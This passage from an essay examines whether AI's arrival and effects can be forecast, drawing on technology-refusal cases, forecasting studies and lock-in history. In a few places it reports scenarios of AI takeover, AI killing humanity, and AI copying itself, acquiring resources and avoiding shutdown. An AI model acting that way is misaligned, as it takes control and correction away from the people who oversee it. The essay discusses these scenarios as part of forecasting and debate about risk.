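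So the mechanism works only if a rival is strong enough to matter and close enough to act. The technology must also give a large advantage fairly soon and have no good substitute, and the competitors must be unable to make and verify an agreement to refuse it. Dafoe thinks determinism works better over longer periods and larger areas. A historian who studies one laboratory for a year will see people making choices, while one who studies a continent over 500 years will mostly see the effects of competition.

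The pressure also varies with world politics. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that when competition among states increases, leaders fear attack or coercion and become more willing to enact policies that speed up the adoption of technology. If that is right, a government's need for the latest AI depends partly on how threatening its rivals are, which diplomacy can change.

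The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests more generally that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. It doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive or in what order. Bostrom notes that it could be false if some possible technology is too difficult to develop however long people work on it, or if people never develop it even though research continues in other areas.

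Another of his conjectures, the singleton hypothesis, is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of the world. A democratic world government, a global dictatorship or an all-powerful AI would qualify.

Dafoe's mechanism would not operate under a singleton, which could refuse a technology for as long as it lasted because it would have no rivals to overtake it. It could also make the completion conjecture false by banning one line of research forever and allowing the rest. Someone who accepts both of Bostrom's conjectures therefore has to think either that the important capabilities will arrive before the singleton does or that the singleton will want them. The singleton hypothesis also says very little about what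 kind of society to expect, since either the best or the worst government imaginable would fulfil it.

Humanity might learn to refuse technologies without going that far. Kulveit objects that Mechanize's founders treat our present lack of coordination as permanent. He thinks that a civilisation better at acting on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop, and that people building tools for coordination are in a race with people building replacements for human labour. Another participant thought the people building coordination tools had almost no chance of winning. But Kulveit's objection holds if they have any chance at all, because Mechanize's founders claim that the future is already settled.

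### How long refusals have lasted

People have turned down a number of technologies that they could have had.

| What people refused | Start | How long it lasted, up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of nuclear weapons in war | 1945 | 81 years so far |
| Biological weapons in the United States | 1969 | 57 years so far |
| Nuclear power in Austria | 1978 | 48 years so far |
| Approval to build new nuclear reactors in the United States | 1978 | 34 years, until 2012 |
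| Blinding laser weapons, under an international treaty | 1995 | 31 years so far |
| Cloned human babies | 1997 | 29 years so far |

Some of these cases are less impressive than they look. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to develop them for almost two decades. American power companies had largely stopped wanting new reactors, so regulators had few applications to refuse. Austrians voted narrowly against switching on a nuclear plant that had already been built, but the country could get its electricity from other sources.

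Barnett and colleagues say much the same about nuclear power, which is easy to give up because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do a similar job. They think nuclear weapons are the better test because nothing else comes close to their power. Several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They also point to failed attempts to control the printing press, to keep industrial machinery inside Britain, and to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

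Nuclear weapons are a mixed example, however. A commenter in Kulveit's discussion pointed out that the world has far fewer of them than at the peak of the Cold War, and that countries have managed not to use them. Secrecy can also slow a technology's spread for a long time. Another commenter noted that China kept silk production from spreading westward from about 100 BCE until some time between 200 and 600 CE, although foreigners had strong reasons to want it.

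Mechanize's founders accept that human cloning is a counterexample, but they don't think we can learn much from it. A cloned genius takes as long to grow up as anyone else, so a country that allowed cloning would wait decades for any benefit. This is a reasonable explanation of why countries have kept refusing to allow it, and it suggests that AI will be harder to refuse because the benefits come sooner. But one reply in Kulveit's discussion was that delaying superintelligence by even a generation could be very useful if people spent the time learning how to build it properly. Mechanize's founders treat a delay as a failure because they are asking whether the technology will ever exist.

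Drago objects that the essay's claim narrows over the course of the essay. It begins as the claim that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, and becomes the claim that only those with quick and overwhelming advantages are unstoppable. He calls the narrower version unfalsifiable, because any technology that people successfully refuse can be dismissed as not advantageous enough. A month later, Barnett and his co-authors made the same criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares.

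Judging a technology's advantages before seeing whether people refuse it avoids the problem. AI that can do every job would clearly count as advantageous, since it promises large and rapid gains in both wealth and military power. None of the long refusals above involved a technology that offered so much so soon. That is a good reason to expect someone to build such AI, though half a dozen cases can't show that a refusal is impossible.

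People can also speed up the technologies they prefer. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for decades while it was too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. As production grew, costs fell, and renewable energy is now often competitive. Developing protective or less harmful technologies ahead of dangerous ones is called differential technological development. Drago wants the same approach for AI that assists workers. He thinks it would have to start soon, because ordinary people will be much less valuable as customers once they have lost their jobs. Even if solar panels would have become cheap eventually, as Mechanize's founders could reply, a delay of thirty years would have mattered a great deal to the climate.

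### The same machines in different societies

Barnett and colleagues devote only a short passage to whether full automation would be good. They expect cures that greatly extend people's lives, enormous wealth, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much of their determinism but not the good outcome they predict.

Keller thinks that how a society produces things predicts much of what it is like. For example, farming with heavy ploughs rewards physical strength, while farming with hoes lets women do more of the valuable work, and Keller believes this made societies with hoes less patriarchal. Countries with abundant oil or minerals often treat their citizens badly, because the government's income comes from controlling the resource. Keller expects AI to have a similar effect. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to look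 after them, so their welfare would depend on the kindness of rulers or on how much power citizens have when they do no valuable work.

A commenter in Kulveit's discussion took a still darker view, based on weapons. The commenter argued that the powerful have always needed the labour of the masses, yet treated them terribly for most of history. In this view, their treatment improved when firearms made mass armies worthwhile, and will get worse again when AI weapons make those armies useless. Kulveit's side was more cautious, arguing that modern armies are already small enough that a few people could do a lot of harm with them, and that economic power and culture help to restrain them.

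In *Human agency at stake*, senyakk agrees with Mechanize's founders that automation is inevitable, but argues that who benefits depends on who owns the machines. In senyakk's view, automation makes workers redundant and moves wealth upwards if a few investors own the machines, but frees people from work they would rather not do if everyone owns them.

All these writers expect roughly the same machines, but they disagree about whether people will be rich, neglected or oppressed, and about whether people can still decide which. They can't settle this by studying the technology more closely. East and West Germany had the same engineering tradition, and for forty years both had cars, televisions and nuclear power stations, but only East Germany shot people for trying to leave. A determinist can point out that East Germany eventually lost the competition. However, North Korea has lasted nearly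 eighty years, and a system can ruin many lives before competition removes it.

Keller makes a similar point about the end of the British Empire. Britain was too small to hold such a large empire forever, so someone could have predicted that the United States, India, Canada and Australia would become independent. But Canada and Australia separated from Britain slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The forecast of independence would have been correct but left out much of what mattered to the people who lived there.

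The competitive mechanism may even count against Mechanize's optimism, because it favours whatever makes a society rich and strong, and caring for people who can't contribute may do neither. Barnett has estimated a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and two in three within 100. In replies to Kulveit's discussion, he says people could live on welfare, charity, help from relatives, investments, or jobs such as childcare where customers prefer a human. He expects so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy.

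Looking after people might indeed be cheap. Suppose it reduced a country's growth from 30% a year to 29.7%. After twenty years, the country's economy would be only about 5% smaller than that of a rival that spent nothing on its people. Spending on that scale would hardly hurt the country's ability to compete, but it wouldn't help either. Whether people got the money would depend on laws, on who owned the AI, and on whether anyone could make the owners share, which are political matters that the inevitability of the technology doesn't settle.

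### Are Barnett's two positions consistent?

In 2024 Barnett thought it was a cop-out to say that where a society ends up is easier to predict than how it gets there. A year later he predicted the end but not the route, as in the chess argument, when he compared civilisation to water that will reach the valley floor whatever anyone puts in its path.

He can answer most of this. In 2024 he accepted that some processes have predictable endpoints, and asked for evidence that AI is one of them. The long record of inventions that several people made at once is such evidence, at least for the claim that someone will build AI that can do every job. No similar record exists for what goals such an AI would have, or for whether it would kill us. Yudkowsky and Soares largely agree with him about the technology, since they also expect people to eventually do whatever physics allows. So someone can consistently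 believe that such an AI will be built and doubt that it will kill everyone.

His doubts are harder to reconcile with the essay's statement that the future course of civilisation is, to a first approximation, already fixed. Barnett doesn't seem to believe this about the things most people care about. He considers a violent AI takeover unlikely but possible. In 2023 he described a future in which people gradually hand power to AIs whose values then drift, until humans lose control or die out. He gave it a probability of no more than 50% and still regards it as his best guess about how AI could go wrong. He has also written that people might one day lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

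He could say that these odds reflect only his own ignorance, and that the outcome is already fixed, like the hidden number that produces the same draws as the urn. But then he would need evidence that nothing people do now can change it. A commenter in Kulveit's discussion compared the situation to a car travelling at 60 miles an hour. The car will certainly stop, but its passengers care whether it stops gently or hits a wall. Barnett opposes slowing down because he thinks that a pause would do little to prevent a violent takeover, and that even if it did help, faster medical progress would save billions of lives. Both claims might be true, but they concern the benefits and harms of a pause and need their own evidence.

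Some of his optimism comes from what he counts as a good outcome. He objects to AIs seizing power by force, but thinks a peaceful and legal transfer of power to them would probably be good, or at least neutral. Someone who regards any permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe could agree with all his forecasts and be much more frightened by them.

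## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

Barnett's odds on wages are for 20 and 100 years ahead, so nobody can check them yet. A few older forecasts of that length have nearly reached their target dates. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He also thought that people would need to work only about 15 hours a week.

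Keynes was right about living standards. Output per person is now about seven times its 1929 level in the United States and more than four times in Britain. His forecast was bolder than it looks today because, by his own account, living standards in the centres of civilisation had never varied by more than a factor of two in the 4,000 years before 1700. He based it on the much shorter record since then, and it required growth to average between 1.4% and 2.1% a year for a century.

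Keynes was wrong about working hours. Full-time workers in America worked about 69 hours a week in 1830, 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. If hours had kept falling at the pace of the century before he wrote, the working week would be about 25 hours by 2030. He expected the decline to speed up, but it continued at roughly the same pace until 1970 and then stopped. Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* attributes this to the well-off taking most of the productivity gains since the 1980s. Another explanation is that many people seem to have preferred bigger houses to more free time. Pecchi and Piga write in *Revisiting Keynes* that he had assumed people freed from want would lose the desire to consume for its own sake.

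In 1930, Keynes said that progress would depend partly on "our determination to avoid wars and civil dissensions" (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2012). The Second World War began nine years later. He wrote as the Great Depression was starting, and American output per person fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. A forecast that applied his growth rates to the next three years would have been badly wrong, but he was right about living standards over the next ninety. His forecast is a good example of an endpoint that was easier to predict than the path to it. But it is only one example, and people remember it partly because it came true.

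### Why old predictions are hard to score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better evidence of accuracy than famous successes and failures. His employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He searched for past forecasting exercises and commissioned a new study of them, but concluded that the exercises offered few lessons.

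Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". By 2000 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no computer could hold a sensible conversation, so whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as a high IQ. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they were 50% confident in each, but terribly if they were 90% confident.

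Even precise forecasts are hard to judge without knowing how difficult they were. A forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But adding the same number of people every year as in the mid-1970s would have given about 6 billion, which is about as close. Muehlhauser found that few forecasting exercises allowed a comparison with such a simple method. Most of the forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers.

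In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. The success rate was about 80% in computing and communications and below 50% in the other fields. Muehlhauser also examined these forecasts in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016).

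Kahn and Wiener were clearly overconfident, since more than half of the forecasts they called "very likely" should have come true. They may have done better on computing because the cost of electronics followed a steady trend that they could extrapolate. But we can't determine from a single list with a single deadline whether accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. Testing that requires the same people to answer the same questions over several different periods.

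### Nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a small study of long-range forecasts. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change or regions would break away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the results in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last 25-year questions came due in 2022.

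The researchers chose topics that change slowly, and left out countries such as Iceland that would have made the task too easy. Some of the forecasters specialised in the topic, while the rest were well-educated generalists. The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

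| Years ahead | Nuclear status: base rate | Nuclear status: generalists | Nuclear status: specialists | Borders: base rate | Borders: all forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The base-rate columns show the score of a hypothetical forecaster who knew in advance how often such events would happen and gave every country the same probability. Nobody knew that frequency at the time, so beating this score was an achievement.

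Forecasts that looked further ahead had larger errors on both topics, partly because more happens in 25 years than in five. Even the imaginary forecaster's score got worse, because 2% of the nuclear questions had come true after five years and 12% after 25. Comparing the forecasters with the base rate over each period is a fairer test of whether skill fades. On borders, their error was two-thirds of the base-rate error at five years and nearly nine-tenths at 25, so they had lost most of their advantage. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was still only half the base-rate error at 25 years.

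Accuracy depended more on the topic than on how far ahead the forecasts looked. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, reports how well the forecasters separated events that happened from events that did not. A score of 1 means they always gave higher probabilities to the events that happened, and 0.5 means they did no better than chance. The specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear questions 25 years ahead (to 2022), while the forecasters scored only 0.86 on border questions five years ahead (to 2002).

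One plausible reason is that a bomb requires years of engineering that specialists can follow, whereas Tetlock and colleagues think the causes of border changes are less well understood. But the evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and the researchers counted two of them in both rounds. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all their answers were zero. The questions also came from a fairly quiet period of history, and Tetlock and colleagues chose them to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

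They also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it beyond 25 years. On that curve, the border forecasters do no better than a coin toss after a little over fifty years, while the nuclear specialists still do better than a coin toss after a hundred. The curve doesn't show whether accuracy ever recovers, because its formula only allows errors to grow.

Some questions should become easier to forecast over longer horizons. In nine of the 40 border questions, the change happened within 25 years. If that rate held, a typical border on the list would have an even chance of changing within about 70 years and a 92% chance within 250. Whether a border will change is therefore hardest to predict at around 70 years and becomes easier after that, as with the single absorbing state discussed earlier. But someone can be confident that a border will have moved by 2250 without knowing where it will be.

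### What a quiet period hides

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, the specialists in nuclear weapons gave an average of 5% and the others gave 13%. For the next hundred years, the two groups' averages were nearly the same, at 40% and 42%.

No nuclear war had happened by 2022, so the specialists have the better score so far. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have had an average error of 0.85 and the others 0.73. One event would have reversed the ranking, even though the forecasters' reasoning in 1997 would have been the same. We also can't tell from the absence of nuclear war whether the risk was really 5% a year or close to zero.

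It is very hard to judge predictions of catastrophe by forecasters' track records. Until a rare disaster occurs, forecasters who play down the risk will look more accurate than those who warn of it, even if the warnings give the correct probability. The forecasts that have been scored are useful evidence about gradual change but much weaker evidence about sudden and irreversible events.

### Prices that follow a trend

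There is far more data on technology costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected price histories for 53 technologies. They forecast prices from earlier dates in these histories, using only what was known at the time, and compared the forecasts with actual prices to measure how quickly the errors grew.

Their method assumes that costs follow a trend with random shocks. If y is the logarithm of the cost in year t, then

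yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the average yearly change and n is that year's shock. A shock does not wear off, so next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended up. Forecasters also have to estimate μ from the past, and a small mistake about it builds up every year. If they estimate it from m earlier changes, and the shocks are independent and have standard deviation K, the variance of the error after τ years is K²(τ + τ²/m).

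Suppose a technology's price falls by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of about 10%, and the forecaster has twenty years of past changes to learn from. A typical error in the forecast price is about 10% after one year, but a factor of about two after 25 years. Yet the chance that the technology costs more than it does today falls from about one in six after one year to about one in a hundred after ten. The direction of change becomes easier to predict even as the price becomes harder, because the combined effect of the shocks grows more slowly than the trend.

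Real-world cost trends are noisy. The price of solar panels fell from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013, yet Farmer and Lafond still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Some other technologies did not get cheaper. After inflation, coal costs about the same as in 1890, and nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. Experts failed to predict the rise in nuclear costs for decades, and their forecasts for American plants were too low by a factor of about three.

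Wright's law is a rival method that predicts a product's cost from how much of it people have made, instead of from the passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that they usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

These methods work only for technologies that already exist and have a price history. Nobody could have used them in 1930 to forecast the cost of solar panels, and Popper's argument about future knowledge suggests that no statistical method will be able to make that kind of forecast. They might help to predict the cost of computing power for AI, but they can't predict an AI's goals, which have no price history to extrapolate.

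### What forecasters believed about AI in 2023

Nobody can yet score forecasts about the long-run effects of AI, but researchers can record what people believe and why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and other members of the effective altruism community. The two groups spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, debating and making forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute released the results in March 2024.

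At the start of the study, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After eight weeks, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

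The sceptics and the worried participants largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But when the researchers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

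The researchers also asked about the next thousand years, and broadened the bad outcomes beyond extinction to include AI killing half of humanity or making people's lives much worse.

| When a bad outcome happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

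Each figure is a median, so the columns don't add up exactly. The gap between the two groups shrinks from about 27 percentage points in 2100 to 10 in 3023. The sceptics expected much of the same trouble, but later, and the worried group thought a society that got through this century would probably be safe. As with nuclear war in 1997, people who disagreed sharply about the coming decades made fairly similar forecasts for the long run.

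The two groups still disagreed about extinction. The worried group's forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times as high as the sceptics', while its forecast of the broader set of outcomes by the same date was only about five times as high. So much of the apparent agreement comes from the broader definition, even without the longer time horizon. A sceptic who expects AI to make life miserable in 2600 and a worried specialist who expects it to kill everyone in 2050 both add to the 3023 totals.

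Forecasters can also agree without being accurate. Two people who know nothing about a distant century may both give middling probabilities because neither has a reason to say anything else. Many participants in both groups stressed that they were not confident about such distant events.

The next few years will not do much to settle the argument either. The researchers looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that question would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world, and thought it was unlikely to appear so soon. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted.

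### More recent forecasts

The institute has since set up a larger panel that repeatedly answers questions about AI. Its launch showed how easily people can misread a forecast. Commenters on the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, noticed that the institute's report had presented some answers as the probability of a scenario, when the respondents had predicted how a vote would divide. These differ because someone can expect a scenario to get 55% of the vote and be almost certain that it will win. The institute corrected the wording.

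*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a detailed story rather than a set of probabilities. In it, an AI company automates programming in early 2027, then uses its AIs to speed up research and reaches superintelligence within about a year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races ahead and its AIs kill everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its AIs, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

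The scenario gives dates, so readers can compare its early chapters with what happens. That makes it more useful than the vague forecasts that frustrated Muehlhauser. But both endings follow from the same chapters, so even a perfect record up to the split would be no evidence for one ending over the other. If the early predictions do poorly, that might only mean the same events will come later.

### Late forecasts and wrong forecasts

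Forecasts of new technology often get the event right and the date wrong. The 1964 prediction of high-IQ machines looks much better now than it did in 2000. If AI brings the working week down to 15 hours by 2060, people may say the same about Keynes's prediction. But forecasters can always claim that an event is merely late unless they set a deadline, as Tetlock's questions do.

A forecaster can get both the event and its timing right. One of Tetlock's forecasters wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. By contrast, the people who expected cheap electricity from nuclear power were wrong about the outcome, not just its timing, because costs rose.

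A delay in the arrival of advanced AI might change what happens as well as when. If the sceptics are right that AI will not become the dominant force until 2450, people will have four centuries to learn how to control it and to build institutions that don't yet exist, compared with about twenty years if the worried group is right. The disagreement about the date therefore matters, because two people who both expect AI to take over eventually may have good reason to expect different results.

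The forecasting record does not directly test whether a society would recover from losing control of its AIs. Keynes's forecast survived a depression and a world war because economies recovered and kept growing. That is good evidence that average income in rich countries can return to its trend after a few terrible decades. But neither event removed people's ability to rebuild, so the forecast's survival is no evidence that a society would recover from losing control of its AIs.

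### Forecasting what people do with technology

Keynes was much better at predicting how much people would produce than what they would do with it. Similarly, some AI forecasts describe what a machine will be able to do but leave open who will own it, whether people will vote to restrict it, or whether anyone will use it as its makers intended. Benchmarks can measure whether a program writes good code, but there is no similar test for whether programmers will share in the profits.

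The accuracy of long-range forecasts doesn't divide cleanly between technical and social subjects. Population is a social subject, but forecasters in 1980 came close to the right figure for 2000 because most of the people who would be alive then had already been born. Experts got nuclear costs, which are partly technical, wrong for decades. Forecasts on any subject seem to be more accurate when change is slow and the record is long. The social effects of AI are so hard to forecast because they may come quickly and there is almost no record of them.

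Knowing the future economic results might not help much either. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their 22 participants to suppose that the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, several times its normal rate. Ten said this would make an existential catastrophe from AI more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would mean that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others thought it would mean that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

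## How often do early accidents have lasting effects?

Long-range forecasting would be hopeless if small accidents usually decided what happened decades later, but much easier if most had no lasting effect. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) used a model to show how an accident could have lasting effects. Arthur had set out an early version of the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

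### Two technologies and a queue of buyers

The model has two new technologies, A and B, that do the same job, such as petrol and steam engines for the first cars. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

Arthur was mainly interested in increasing returns, where a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because engineers improve a machine by seeing how it fails in use. Suppose technologies A and B compete, and buyers get 15 points from the one they naturally prefer and 10 from the other, plus 2 points for every earlier buyer who chose the same one. If A is one buyer ahead, buyers who prefer B still choose it, because 2 extra points don't make up for losing 5. Once A is three buyers ahead, its lead is worth 6 points,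 so even they choose A. Every later buyer does the same, because each sale widens A's lead.

Until one technology leads by three buyers, A's lead rises or falls by one with each buyer, depending on which technology that buyer happens to prefer. This works like a game in which two friends start with three coins each and bet one coin on each toss until one of them has all six. Both technologies start with an even chance of winning. If the first buyer prefers A, A's chance rises to two-thirds. If the second does too, it rises to five-sixths, and a third in a row makes A the winner. On average, the winner is decided after nine buyers, even if millions follow.

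Under constant returns, earlier buyers add nothing to a technology's value, so everyone chooses the one they already prefer. A might be ten buyers ahead after the first hundred, with 55% of the market, but chance leads grow much more slowly than the number of buyers. After 10,000 buyers, a typical lead is about 100, which gives the leader 50.5% of the market. Almost any order of arrival therefore ends in an even split. The market also splits under diminishing returns, where a technology gets worse as it spreads. Hydroelectric power is an example, because engineers use the best dam sites first.

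The odds under increasing returns can be uneven. The online guide *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains how to find the lead that each technology needs to win over the other's fans. If A needs a lead of m and B needs a lead of n, A's chance of winning at the start is n/(m + n). If A's fans prefer it by 11 points instead of 5, B needs a lead of six to win them over, while A still needs only three. A's more devoted fans therefore raise its chance of winning to two in three.

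The worse technology can win. In one of Arthur's examples, the first buyer gets 10 points from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and would be better once about 30 people had adopted it. All the buyers have the same tastes, so they choose A every time. This outcome is wasteful but completely predictable, while the outcome in the earlier example is unpredictable and might not be wasteful.

Arthur also concluded that small taxes or subsidies can't undo lock-in. In the example with 15 and 10 points, a subsidy of just over 1 point would win back the next B fan when A is three buyers ahead, but it would take more than 195 points when A is 100 buyers ahead. This result holds only if the benefits of a larger following keep growing. Arthur noted that if they level off, both technologies may survive.

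### The keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) used its history to argue that economists can't explain some features of the present without knowing how they came about. David thought the arrangement of the keys was an accident. The invention of the typewriter was not much of one, since by his account Christopher Latham Sholes was the fifty-second man to invent it.

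Sholes and his partners applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters tended to jam when someone typed quickly, and the typist couldn't see the result because the bars struck the underside of the paper. Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. The gunmaker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics made the last changes. One was to move the R, which let salesmen type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, using only the top row.

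QWERTY's early lead was tiny. The United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines when the 1880s began. Rival machines with no typebars to jam soon appeared. Some used the Ideal keyboard, whose home row had ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which people developed in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. A typist's training was useful only on a machine with the same layout. As more typists learned QWERTY, employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which gave learners more reason to train on QWERTY. Manufacturers adapted to the typists because they could change their machines' layout cheaply, while typists found it hard to relearn.

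David believed that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He cited 1940s Navy experiments with a rival keyboard that August Dvorak had helped to patent in 1932. The experimenters reported that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's keyboard. They wrote in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) that they searched several major libraries for the Navy's report on Dvorak's keyboard before getting it from a group that promoted the keyboard.

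In the Navy's test, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard went from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists given further training on QWERTY improved by only 28%. But the testers compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests hid much of the QWERTY group's early progress. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this alone cut its measured gain by almost half. They also cited an expert who said that Dvorak, by then a naval officer, had run the experiment himself.

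The same expert, Earle Strong, ran a more careful test for the US government in 1956. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's keyboard as they had on QWERTY. They then kept practising on it while ten equally skilled typists practised on QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved faster. A few months after announcing the experiment, the government decided to keep QWERTY, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

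Strong's test is good evidence that an office in 1956 shouldn't have switched to Dvorak. It is weaker evidence about which keyboard people should have learned in 1890, since everyone he tested already knew QWERTY. But studies of hand and finger movements suggest that the two keyboards differ by only a few percentage points, so the world probably hasn't lost much by using QWERTY.

QWERTY could still be path dependent. Kay concluded in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) that specific historical circumstances strongly influenced its development, as David and Arthur had argued. Kay also found, in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), that QWERTY and its relatives, such as the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ, were efficient solutions to the problems of their time and place. These findings are compatible because, if several layouts would have worked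 well, an accident could have decided between them without doing much harm.

### When is lock-in a waste?

Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that economists often confuse harmless lock-in with the wasteful kind. Someone who parts their hair on the left one morning may do so for life and lose nothing by it. People who buy a house near a factory that closes a year later may regret the purchase, but it was a sensible decision given what they knew. They count lock-in as wasteful only if a better choice was available and someone who knew about it, or could have found out, could have arranged for people to make it.

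Liebowitz and Margolis think early accidents rarely have lasting effects in markets, because anyone who recognises a better option can make money from it. The owner of a superior technology can sell it at a loss to the first customers and recover the money from later ones. A landowner who wants firms to move to a new town can do much the same.

Their main example is the contest between Betamax and VHS video recorders. Sony began selling the Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its tapes held an hour. The makers of VHS used a larger cassette, which gave more recording time at the same picture quality. RCA introduced a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Beta. Sony lost its early lead because customers wanted to record whole films and football games.

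Laboratory evidence also suggests that people can switch away from inferior products. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether people in experimental markets would stay with a worse product and found no cases in which they did, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). However, a few people in a laboratory can probably coordinate a switch more easily than millions of typists could.

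Economists who want to know whether markets fail care mainly about waste, but harmless lock-in is just as much of a problem for forecasters. Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and people can drive on either side of the road. Everyone will eventually use the same side, but nobody can predict which. Neither side is better, so the outcome wastes nothing, yet it could last for centuries.

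This kind of lock-in can also end if someone can move everyone at once. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right one morning in September 1967. No driver could safely have switched first, but the government could change the rule for all of them.

### Running history again

Typewriter history happened only once, so nobody can check whether the Ideal keyboard would have won if touch typing had begun on a different machine. Researchers can, however, repeat smaller social processes. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment with a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked.

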